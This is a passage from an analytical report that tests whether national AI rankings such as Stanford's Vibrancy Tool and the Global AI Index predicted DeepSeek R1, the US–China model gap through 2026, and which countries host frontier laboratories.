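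The sliders are of limited help. A user who removes policy, public opinion, education, diversity and responsible AI raises the weight of notable models from 3.7% to only 5.4%. Stanford's own innovation sub-index, which also leaves out the economy, gives them 8.0%, but papers and citations make up 25.9% of it (own calculations, assuming that the pillars keep their weights). A user can make models dominate only by turning down nearly everything else, which leaves little more than a count of models, itself a rival predictor. No setting can add model quality or unlisted clusters, because the tool has no data on them.

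Another defence is that the breadth is deliberate. Stanford HAI's press release, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, says that the tool measures the strength of AI ecosystems, and an ecosystem includes laws and public attitudes. This fairly answers the criticism that the score measures the wrong thing, but it also means that the score was not built to identify frontier developers. Policy can also be measured outside a general score. The Portulans Institute survey includes separate indices for responsible AI and for AI and democratic values.

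The most interesting defence of counting policy is that capability follows from it. Fattorini and colleagues argue that good policy frameworks can create incentives for research and commercial adoption. If so, a national strategy could be a leading indicator, and its 4.4% share of the score would be useful in a forecast even though publishing a strategy does not itself add capability.

The history is mixed. China published its national AI plan in 2017, before nearly all of its leading language models, which fits the argument. Canada published a national strategy even earlier that year, but the world's best models since then have come from other countries. The United States published a research plan in 2016 and launched its American AI Initiative in February 2019, by which time it had already ranked first since 2018 in Stanford's retrospective scores. Three countries are too few to settle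 the question, but in the United States, the most successful of them, much of the capability existed before the strategy.

Later evidence is also discouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more countries are adopting formal strategies, especially lower-income economies, while advanced model development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a few countries. WITSA found in its 2026 index that countries are converging fastest and differ least in strategies, data rules, computing and training programmes, but differ more in forming companies that turn research and capital into products. WITSA represents technology companies, so it may have an interest in this conclusion, and its comparison doesn't follow countries over time. Still, an indicator becomes less useful for forecasting as countries' scores on it converge, even if strategies do some good.

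One trend in Stanford's coverage data could support the defence. The number of countries with any foundation model on record rose from two in 2020 to 15 in 2023 (own calculation from the coverage rates), when many governments had strategies. But training a modest model also became much cheaper in those years, and record-keeping may have improved. Most of the 15 countries were also nowhere near the frontier.

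Laws may well follow AI capability rather than help create it. Fattorini and colleagues write that legislative activity has increased "in response to the rapid pace of AI development and deployment". Parliaments may be passing AI laws because AI products have already arrived, often from abroad. A proper test would compare countries that adopted a strategy or law, before and after adoption, with similar countries that did not. It would also separate funded programmes from documents, which Stanford's yes-or-no indicator can't do.

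## Did the rankings anticipate DeepSeek and China's progress?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, partly because investors doubted that frontier AI would keep needing so many of its chips. R1 is a good test of whether the scores can anticipate such events, because its release has an unusually clear date for an event in AI and three of the four main rankings had published new editions in the preceding five months.

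### The last editions before R1

The Global AI Index gives the leading country 100 points. China scored 62 in June 2023, according to the news report *AI arms race*, and 54 in September 2024. Raconteur attributes the low 2024 score to a restrictive operating environment, a relative lack of AI talent and weak government strategy. Stanford's November 2024 ranking gave the United States 70.06 points and China 40.17. Fattorini and colleagues wrote that the United States had overtaken China in 2018 and had since "further reinforced its lead position". Oxford Insights moved China from 16th place in December 2023 to 23rd in December 2024.

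| Edition | Published | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index 2023 | June 2023 | 1st (100) | 2nd (62) |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2023 | December 2023 | 1st | 16th |
| Global AI Index 2024 | September 2024 | 1st (100) | 2nd (54) |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2023 data | November 2024 | 1st (70.06) | 2nd (40.17) |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2024 | December 2024 | 1st | 23rd |

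Anyone who read all three in December 2024 would have concluded that China was losing ground.

China's score in the Global AI Index fell, but its lead over third-placed Singapore grew from 12 points to 22 (own calculation), because Singapore fell further, from 50 points to 32. Either the United States had pulled away from every other country, or new indicators had widened the gaps between scores. The index's adjustment for country size does not explain China's low score. AI capacity relative to population and economy makes up 25% of the index, and on this part China had only 33 points and the United States 73. If the makers add the relative and absolute parts and rescale the total so that the leader gets 100, China would have had about 56 points on absolute capacity alone (own calculation), barely more than its actual 54.

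Stanford's sub-indices for 2023 give a hint of China's progress that is not visible in the overall score. China came closest to the United States on innovation, the sub-index most closely related to building models, with 67% of the American score, compared with 57% overall and 46% on economic competitiveness (own calculations). The economic sub-index is hard to take seriously as a guide to China's prospects, because China scored 27.09 points, less than one point ahead of Luxembourg.

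The Oxford Insights result would be the worst miss of the three if judged as a forecast of model-building, though it wasn't intended as one. China rose 15 places to eighth in the 2025 edition, the first after R1. But that edition also used a new framework, so the rise is weak evidence of what changed in China during the year.

### What R1 achieved

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced such models to the market in September 2024 with o1-preview, and released the full o1 on 5 December. DeepSeek's own paper compared R1 with o1:

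| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |

The differences are mostly tiny. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's lead there is less than a fifth of a problem (own calculation). If the two models were equally capable, China was 46 days behind.

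Other estimates of the lag are higher or lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models from different years. On this scale, R1 came 130 days after the first public proprietary model with the same score. Counting back 130 days from 20 January gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, so R1 had caught up with the preview but not yet with o1 itself (own calculation). Stanford HAI writes that R1 "briefly matched the top U.S. model" in February 2025. The lag was therefore zero, six weeks or four months, depending on the measure, and by any of these measures China had a frontier laboratory as this report defines it.

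People who followed model releases had two months' notice, and some of them took DeepSeek seriously before January. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024, in the same week that Stanford published its ranking. Its V3 model, released in December, scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Money that left no trace

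DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek had never raised venture capital when it released R1.

Stanford gets its investment figures from Quid, a data company. The figures cover private investment, mergers, minority stakes, public offerings and newly funded companies. They don't include what a fund spends on its own subsidiary's salaries and electricity, because that spending involves no deal. DeepSeek could therefore build a frontier model with its parent fund's money while adding almost nothing to China's investment total.

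State money is a separate gap in the data. Lynch (2026) notes in *Inside the AI Index* that private investment figures probably understate Chinese spending on AI, because the government also invests through state-initiated "guidance funds", which are meant to serve its priorities as well as earn a return. By one estimate, these funds deployed $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023. Including the AI share would raise China's total considerably, but it wouldn't have revealed DeepSeek, which a private hedge fund financed.

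Even complete data on DeepSeek's funding would probably not have helped the ranking anticipate R1. If High-Flyer had spent $1 billion on DeepSeek in 2023 and Quid had recorded all of it, China's score would have risen by only 0.05 points, because American investment of $67.22 billion sets the top of the scale and the effective weight is 3.63%. Counting R1 as one more notable model would have added 0.06 points (own calculations). The 30-point gap would have been almost unchanged. A single company hardly affects a score that averages dozens of national totals, even though a single company can be enough to put a country at the frontier of AI.

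Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since raised billions. Investment data will now include that money, well after the event that made the company famous.

### The gap since R1

China did much of its catching up in 2024, after the year Stanford's data covered but before Stanford published its ranking. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, a separate annual report, found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU at the end of 2023 and by 0.3 points a year later. On HumanEval, a programming test, the lead shrank from 31.6 points to 3.7. On Arena, it shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. When Stanford's ranking reported that the United States had reinforced its lead, most of the lead that these tests had shown for 2023 was already gone.

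The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took a less favourable view of the Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American models. It also saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies near the front. This matters for a national forecast because China's position no longer depended on DeepSeek.

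In 2026 the estimates spread further apart. Stanford HAI put the lead of Anthropic's best model at 2.7% in March. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year but fell to 9% in May and 6% in June.

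Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. Axios wrote that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing Arena's votes on front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and reported Moonshot's claim that it was comparable to the best American ones. But it was well behind them in a joint government test of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models.

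In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its Intelligence Index, an average of benchmark results, and China's best model went from 3 points behind to 12. By early December the gap was 18 points. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, gives the scores as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 12th place.

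| Date | Best Chinese model on the measure | Measure | Gap to the American leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 130 days |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Arena votes (Stanford HAI) | none, briefly |
| March 2026 | not named | Arena votes (Stanford HAI) | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Government tests (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Government tests (CAISI) | about 6 months |
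| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 95 days |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index, old tests (Artificial Analysis) | 3 points |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index, new tests (Artificial Analysis) | 12 points |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index (Raschka) | 64 days |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index, new tests (祁) | 18 points |

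### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement is about units. Stanford's 2.7% is the difference between two Arena ratings, 1,503 and 1,464, divided by the lower one (own calculation). But the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary, so only the 39-point difference has a fixed meaning. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the votes and the difference would stay the same, but the American lead would fall to 1.6% when calculated this way.

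CAISI uses a scale of the same mathematical form, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 14 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time (own calculations). Arena's 39-point gap multiplies the odds of winning a vote by only 1.25. The two results are compatible because most Arena votes are on requests that both models can handle, whereas CAISI deliberately includes tasks that weaker models fail.

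The choice of tests matters at least as much as the scale. CAISI's own results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grouped by subject, show how far the answer can move within one study:

| Subject (own calculation from CAISI's results) | Average American lead, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (three tests) | 2 |
| Natural sciences (two tests) | 5.5 |
| Software engineering (two tests) | 20.5 |
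| Abstract reasoning (one test) | 33 |
| Hacking (one test, partly estimated) | 39 |

Both models answer nearly all the mathematics questions correctly, so those tests can't show a gap. In software, the American lead was 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 34 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Training on public tests may explain the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, V4 appeared to be about two months behind.

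The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's chart of a widening gap with the older Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. The suspicion is reasonable, and no outsider can check PortBench. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and Artificial Analysis, which has no government behind it, also found a larger gap when it moved to tests with mostly private questions or answers. CAISI's estimate of the size of the gap therefore looks credible. Its finding that the gap is widening is more doubtful, because its next overall assessment, of GLM-5.2, implied a shorter lag than the one before.

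Artificial Analysis' revision of its index makes it possible to separate the effect of the tests from that of the models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points and fourth place on the old version of the index. The same model scored 46 on the new version. The gap grew from 3 points to 18. The new tests account for 9 points of that growth, and later changes in the scores, mainly from newer American models, account for the other 6 (own calculation). 祁 thinks the revision was fair, because a model's value now lies more in long, difficult work than in answering factual questions. The gap on the new index varies by test. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result of any model on one test of working in a computer terminal, but it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

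Estimates of the lag in days or months depend on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release and then drops, so an assessment timed to a release, as most are, shows China's lag at its smallest. Raschka's method can also overstate the lag because it counts from the publication of the weights. People could already use Kimi K3 11 days before then, and counting from that date would cut its lag from 95 days to 84 (own calculation). The same caution applies to Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. That estimate compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, so it approximates the gap between countries only while the best open-weight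 models are Chinese and the best proprietary ones American.

Together, the measures suggest that China closed much of the gap with American models in 2024 and came closest to parity on public tests and user votes, first with R1 and again in mid-2026. On hard private tests, it stayed several months behind throughout. The newest American models have moved ahead again since October 2026, and it is too early to tell whether this is more than the lead that usually opens between Chinese releases.

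### A wider composite gap

Stanford's next edition came out in November 2025, ten months after R1. It gave the United States 78.60 and China 36.95 for 2024, widening the gap from 29.89 points to 41.65. Over the same period, nearly every measure of the models themselves had shown the gap between the two countries shrinking.

Some of the 12 extra points may be due to Stanford's change of method between the two editions, and some to the scaling, which lowers China's score when the American totals grow faster.

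Still, the widening is unlikely to be purely an artefact, since at least one important indicator, private investment, moved strongly in the same direction. Even as Chinese models were catching up, American private investment in AI rose from 8.7 times China's in 2023 (own calculation) to nearly 12 times in 2024. Lynch reports that it was 23.1 times as large in 2025, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion. These figures exclude High-Flyer and the guidance funds, but both were missing in 2023 too, so their omission can't easily explain why the ratio nearly tripled.

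These trends can coexist because following costs less than leading. A laboratory that knows a method works doesn't have to pay for the experiments that failed, and DeepSeek's rivals could read its papers and download its models. 祁 credits the Chinese advance of the past two years to better algorithms, model designs and training efficiency. Chinese developers also relied to some degree on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Stanford's formulas leave all of this out, adding up each country's resources and output as though countries did not learn from each other. A large American lead in spending may shorten the Chinese lag for a while by giving followers more to copy. According to 祁, American companies are now trying to limit this spread, which would force their pursuers to rely more on their own computing power and data. If they succeed, the spending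 gap would matter more.

### Order and distance

One view is that the rankings failed to anticipate DeepSeek, because they gave no sign that a Chinese laboratory would draw level on some tests within weeks. They reported a trend in the opposite direction, and the reasons Raconteur gives for China's low score did not stop DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's announcement was arguably the most misleading, because its heading described China as "falling behind" when the best Chinese models had been catching up for a year.

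The rankings can be defended on the grounds that Stanford and Tortoise correctly put China second. No lower-ranked country came close to producing a rival to R1. The rankings also reflected American advantages in capital and computing that have lasted. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. On this view, a good Chinese model was consistent with the rankings, and the stock market's surprise at R1 was investors' own mistake.

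The defence holds for the order of countries, but the scores deserve little credit for that, because a list of countries by GDP has the same top two, as does a forecast that repeats the previous year's order. Even the order was not quite stable. Stanford HAI notes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, so a ranking that always put the United States first was usually right but wrong in some months.

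The scores did worse at predicting how far behind China was. Most readers took 70 against 40 to mean that China was far behind, but in building models it was not. The scores did not specify the size of the lag, because no maker has stated how many months or benchmark points a composite point is worth. A crude conversion gives a good or bad forecast depending on how the lag is measured. If Stanford's gap of 29.89 points corresponded to R1's lag of 130 days, then 41.65 points should correspond to about 181 days (own calculation). The lag on the same scale was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the forecast fails badly. But CAISI estimated a lag of about six months for GLM-5.2, so a defender of the scores who chose that measure afterwards could claim that the forecast was almost exactly right.

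The same freedom weakens the best argument for the scores, that the American recovery in late 2026 is the delayed effect of advantages they had already recorded. That may be true, since money buys chips and it can take a year or two to turn chips into better models. But Stanford gave no date by which the wider gap in its scores should show up in the models, so the widening in 2026 does little to confirm those scores, just as the narrowing in 2025 could not refute them. The Global AI Index's 2019 projection that China would overtake the United States was specific enough to be proved wrong. The projected period for this began in December 2024, three months after the same index had cut China's score to 54 and one month before R1.

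## Why do countries without frontier laboratories rank so high?

The eight places below the United States and China are a harder test of the rankings than the obvious top two, because they go to countries such as Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Hardly any of the eight has a frontier laboratory, meaning a developer whose best model is within about a year of the world's best.

### Counting the hits

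The table compares three top-ten rankings with a baseline, the ten largest economies of 2024 by GDP at market exchange rates. The Observer's ranking comes from Taiwan News, and Stanford's for 2025 comes from AffairsCloud. Countries in bold have a frontier laboratory in late 2026. Whether those in italics have one is a matter of judgement.

| Place | Observer, 2025 | Stanford, 2024 edition | Stanford, 2025 edition | GDP |
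|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **United States** | **United States** | **United States** | **United States** |
| 2 | **China** | **China** | **China** | **China** |
| 3 | Singapore | *United Kingdom* | India | Germany |
| 4 | *United Kingdom* | India | *South Korea* | Japan |
| 5 | *South Korea* | UAE | *United Kingdom* | India |
| 6 | France | France | Singapore | *United Kingdom* |
| 7 | Israel | *South Korea* | Spain | France |
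| 8 | Canada | Germany | UAE | Italy |
| 9 | Germany | Japan | Japan | Canada |
| 10 | UAE | Singapore | Canada | Brazil |

South Korea is a borderline case. Edaily reports that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis called it "a clear third" in AI after the United States and China. Its best model, Motif 3 from the startup Motif Technologies, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Money Today (2026) compares that with 63 for an American model. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, led an earlier version of the index with 51 points. If the two versions are roughly comparable, Motif 3 was still below a level that OpenAI had reached eight months earlier.

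Britain's status depends on whether location or ownership decides a laboratory's nationality, since DeepMind is in London but belongs to Google.

| Hits in the top ten (own count) | Observer, 2025 | Stanford, 2024 | Stanford, 2025 | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership decides, South Korea left out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ownership decides, South Korea included | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Location decides, South Korea left out | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
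| Location decides, South Korea included | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

At least six of the ten countries in each ranking are therefore false alarms. This is partly due to the length of the list, since a top ten can have at most four hits if only four countries could qualify. The differences between the AI rankings and a GDP ranking are more informative. The AI rankings leave out some large economies and include five smaller ones: Singapore, South Korea, Israel, the UAE and Spain. Of these five, only South Korea has come near the frontier.

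South Korea is evidence in the scores' favour. It is around twelfth by GDP, yet Stanford ranked it fourth in November 2025. The Korea Times (2026) reported in January that K-EXAONE, from the electronics group LG, was the only model from outside the United States and China among the ten best open-weight models. But this is one country, and the scores' advantage over GDP as a predictor disappears if "about a year" means less than twelve months.

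The rankings agree with each other and with GDP on the top two countries, and first differ at third place. The Observer put Singapore third, while Stanford put Britain third in one edition and India in the next. If South Korea is third in model performance, all of these rankings were wrong, and so was GDP, which puts Germany third.

### Dividing by population

Singapore ranks high mainly because it is small. Raconteur reports that in the 2024 Global AI Index, Singapore scored 100 on intensity, the quarter of the index that adjusts for population and economy, but only 32 overall. By the same rough calculation that put China at about 56 on total capacity, intensity accounts for about 27 of Singapore's 32 points, and Singapore's total capacity is only about 6 on a scale where the United States has 100 (own calculations). The index's actual formula may give Singapore a higher capacity score,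 since the blog IP Wave describes the country as remarkable on both measures.

In *Brainstorm AI Singapore 2024* (2024), a recorded conference talk, one of the index's makers explains that it counts a country's data scientists both in total and relative to population, so that a small country can show that it outperforms. Adjusting for population is sensible for comparing how well countries use what they have, but much less so for predicting who will train a frontier model, because a training run costs a small country as much as a large one.

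IP Wave reports that Singapore spends 18 times as much on AI research as the United States, relative to GDP. But the American economy is about 55 times as large, so Singapore's total would be only about a third of America's (own calculation). The 18-fold figure is so favourable to Singapore that it probably leaves out much of what American companies spend.

Luxembourg is a more extreme case. It came first in Stanford's per-head ranking for 2023 with 46.84 points, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. According to The Korea Times, Luxembourg also had 12.25 AI patents per 100,000 people in Stanford's 2026 data, second only to South Korea and ahead of the United States with 4.68. But Luxembourg has only about 680,000 people, so its rate amounts to about 83 patents, compared with roughly 16,000 in the United States (own calculation).

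Small countries can also gain when a ranking that is supposed to use absolute figures includes ratios. This is how Luxembourg almost caught up with China on Stanford's economic competitiveness sub-index. Fattorini and colleagues explain that Luxembourg ranked in the world's top three for the growth of AI hiring, the concentration of AI talent and the net inflow of people with AI skills. All three are rates, so a country with a few hundred specialists can beat one with a hundred thousand. Together they make up 18 of the sub-index's 63 units of weight. A country with full marks on these three and zero on everything else, including investment, would score 28.6 (own calculation), more than China's 27.09.

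### Announcements and deals

Saudi Arabia rose from 31st place to 14th in the 2024 Global AI Index. Joe White, who co-wrote the index, told Arab News that the rise was "mainly down to this massive $40 billion investment", which the Saudi government had promised but not yet made. His co-author Serena Cesareo said it was "still unclear what they want to do with that money" (*Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy*, 2024).

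Saudi Arabia's results elsewhere in the index were much weaker. EnterpriseAM's *Global AI index sees Saudi AI industry leading Arab world* lists its place in each of the seven sub-pillars:

| Sub-pillar, 2024 | Saudi Arabia's place |
|---|---|
| Government strategy | 1 |
| Commercial ecosystem | 7 |
| Development | 26 |
| Infrastructure | 29 |
| Operating environment | 41 |
| Research | 42 |
| Talent | 60 |

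The median is 29th (own calculation), close to the country's overall place a year earlier. Averaging lets a huge funding pledge offset a shortage of people who could use the money. A frontier laboratory can't substitute money for people in this way, at least in the short run, because chips are of little use without researchers who know how to train models on them. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024) argues in the country's defense that its talent rank does not yet reflect a very large training effort, including a plan to teach basic AI and data skills to a million citizens. That effort may well improve adoption, but frontier laboratories recruit for much more advanced skills.

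Saudi Arabia was still 14th in the Observer's 2025 edition. Stanford's ranking for 2023, which gives no points for pledges, placed it outside the top ten overall but in the top ten for policy and public engagement. That result is uncertain because Stanford had data for only 57% of its indicators for Saudi Arabia and filled the gaps with medians. Fattorini and colleagues kept the country in the ranking because of its strategic importance and ask readers to interpret its results with caution.

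The UAE's fifth place in the same Stanford ranking owes much to financial deals. In 2023, the country ranked in the top three globally for minority stakes in AI companies and for AI companies' public offerings. Each indicator has an effective weight of 2.54%, so together they could have supplied up to 5.08 of the UAE's 22.72 points. Without those 5.08 points, the UAE would have scored 17.64 and fallen behind tenth-placed Singapore (own calculation). This is the largest possible effect, since third place on an indicator can earn far fewer points than first. Public offerings are also irregular, so a country can lead the world in them one year and have none the next.

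Besides the deals, Fattorini and colleagues credit the UAE with fast internet, an inflow of AI talent and a significant number of notable models in 2023. Stanford HAI adds the government's heavy spending on the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi laboratory behind the Falcon models. However, the UAE had ranked 20th in the Global AI Index only two months before Stanford ranked it fifth. In the Global AI Index, it had climbed from 39th to ninth on development within a year but was 48th on talent.

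### India, Spain and France

India benefits from indicators that measure volume. In Stanford's data for 2023, it ranked first in citations of AI conference papers, second in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and third in journal papers. It also ranked second on both counts of social media discussion of AI. These five indicators have a combined effective weight of 12.5%, so they could account for almost half of India's 25.54 points (own calculation). India's population of 1.4 billion helps with all five. A country can do well on them without training a large model, and people can add to the social media counts without working on AI.

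The change of method that lowered India's 2023 rank by three places also lowered Britain's. Britain ranked third for 2023 in the 2024 edition but sixth for the same year in the new one, where it rose to fifth for 2024, according to Outlook Business. The new talent pillar may partly explain India's third place for 2024. AI Spectrum India notes that the pillar fits the country's growing strengths in skills and AI hiring.

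In the Global AI Index, by contrast, India fell. It entered the top ten for the first time in 2024, in tenth place, thanks to what Arab News describes as its large and diverse AI workforce, but was 17th in the 2025 edition. Two rankings published in 2025 thus put India 14 places apart, and the ranks alone don't show whether its AI sector had gained or lost ground.

France and Spain differ even more between the two rankings. In Stanford's 2025 edition, Spain is seventh and France, home to Europe's best-known developer of language models, Mistral, is outside the top ten. The Observer has France sixth and Spain outside the top twenty. In Stanford's 2024 edition, France was also sixth and led Spain by at least 4.39 points. In the 2025 edition it trails Spain by at least 0.81 points, since Spain has 16.37 and tenth-placed Canada 15.56 (own calculations from the tenth-place scores).

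AffairsCloud reports the new order without explaining it, but there are two plausible causes. One is that the revision merged education, which was among France's strengths in 2023 along with policy and infrastructure, into the new talent pillar. The other is the count of AI laws passed, on which France had tied for second place in 2023. The count covers a single year, so a year with fewer new laws would lower France's score even if nothing changed at Mistral. With only 23 indicators left, a fifth of an average indicator's weight is enough to produce a gap of 0.81 points. Whatever the cause, Spain's rank looks like an artefact as a measure of who builds models. Stanford HAI counts two notable models from Europe in 2025, one French and one British, and none from Spain.

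Governments can influence even the count of notable models. Stanford HAI's April 2026 report credited South Korea with five for 2025, against 50 for the United States and 30 for China. South Korea's science ministry asked Stanford to check again. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that Stanford agreed to raise the number to eight, which now includes all five models from a government-sponsored project. The additions may well be justified, since the list is compiled by hand and easily misses work from outside the English-speaking world. At the weights of the 2024 edition, three more models would add 0.22 points to a country's score. Three of the gaps between neighbouring countries in the 2025 top ten are smaller than that (own calculations), so a successful request like South Korea's can move a country up a place.

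### What the high-ranked countries built

Enough time has passed to compare the older rankings with later results. Britain ranked third in the Global AI Index in 2020 and 2021, according to *AI arms race*. Singapore rose from tenth in 2020 to sixth in 2021 and third in 2023, when the UAE ranked 28th. Canada ranked eighth in 2024. None of the four countries had produced a frontier model by late 2026, if a model isn't credited to a country just because it was developed there.

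The best evidence that these countries lack frontier models is indirect. Money Today reports that in August 2026, two Korean models had the highest Artificial Analysis scores outside the United States and China. Motif 3 scored 47 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42. Therefore, no model that Artificial Analysis had tested from Singapore, Britain, Canada, the UAE or France can have scored more than 42, which is 21 points below the American model's 63.

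| Model | Country | Date | Score | A leading American score at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | January 2026 | 32 | 51 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | August 2026 | 47 | 63 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | August 2026 | 42 | 63 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | November 2026 | 26 | 65 |

The French score, from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, is based on the tests introduced in October, so it is not directly comparable with the Korean scores. If Motif 3 lost nine points when the tests changed, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, it would score 38, still well ahead of Mistral Large 4 (own rough calculation, as weaker models may have lost more). South Korea is catching up slowly. Its best model was 19 points behind in January and 16 in August.

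Axios describes what the other countries have made. Canada's Cohere sells its Command A+ models to companies that want to keep sensitive data on their own systems, and it has a deal with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The UAE's Falcon models are designed for Arabic, regional uses and small devices. In Japan, which is ninth in both Stanford editions, Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos. But Fugu Ultra uses American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts, so even if the claim is right, Japan would lose that performance if the Americans withdrew them.

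*Singapore's AI ambitions* (Chandler, 2024) reports that the state gave SEA-LION, Singapore's national language model, $52 million and that 25 researchers worked on it. By then OpenAI had raised $14 billion, about 270 times as much (own calculation). SEA-LION is meant to handle 11 major languages of South-East Asia, which American models, trained mostly on English, handle badly. A test of general ability would be a poor measure of its success.

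Several of these countries also did worse in 2025 than in 2023 on one of the rankings' own measures, the number of notable models produced. In 2023 Germany ranked fourth in the world, and France and the UAE had several notable models each. In 2025 Germany had none, France had one, and the UAE did not appear on Stanford HAI's chart, although that chart covers only selected countries. American and Chinese output also fell between 2024 and 2025, but from a much higher level. Producing notable models in 2023 evidently did not guarantee producing any in 2025, which is a problem for any forecast that relies on past output.

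### Location or ownership

Google DeepMind is the strongest argument that the rankings were right about Britain. Much of its staff works in London, and few people would deny that Google is a frontier developer, so Britain's third or fourth place was correct under a location rule. But it was a weak forecast. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, five years before the first Global AI Index, so anyone could have predicted Britain's position by assuming that nothing would change.

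Some of Britain's false alarm arises because the country gets credit for DeepMind's London researchers in the rankings, while the United States gets credit for their models in the model counts. The researchers raise Britain's measures of AI talent because LinkedIn counts its members where they live. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper belongs to an institution based there, but it files DeepMind's research under Google. Google had 12 notable models in 2025 and Britain had one, so at least 11 of Google's 12 added nothing to the British count (own calculation). Outlook Business likewise lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro among American models.

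Whether to count a laboratory by location or ownership depends on the forecast. Location is a reasonable way to judge whether a country has the people and universities to do frontier work, and it suits a government that hopes some of those people will leave to found companies. Ownership seems better for forecasting strategic advantage. Google decides where to train its models, who may use them and where the profits go, and it answers first to American law. Britain can tax and regulate the London office, but it can't make Google release a model or hold one back for British use. A location rule also needs a threshold, because the large American laboratories employ researchers in many countries, each of which could otherwise claim a frontier laboratory.

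### Capacity short of the frontier

The Global AI Index includes profiting from AI in its definition of capacity, and a country can do that without training large models. It is therefore arguably unfair to judge the index by whether high-ranking countries have frontier laboratories. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Chandler that her country isn't "trying to be an AI superpower" and doesn't "need to be."

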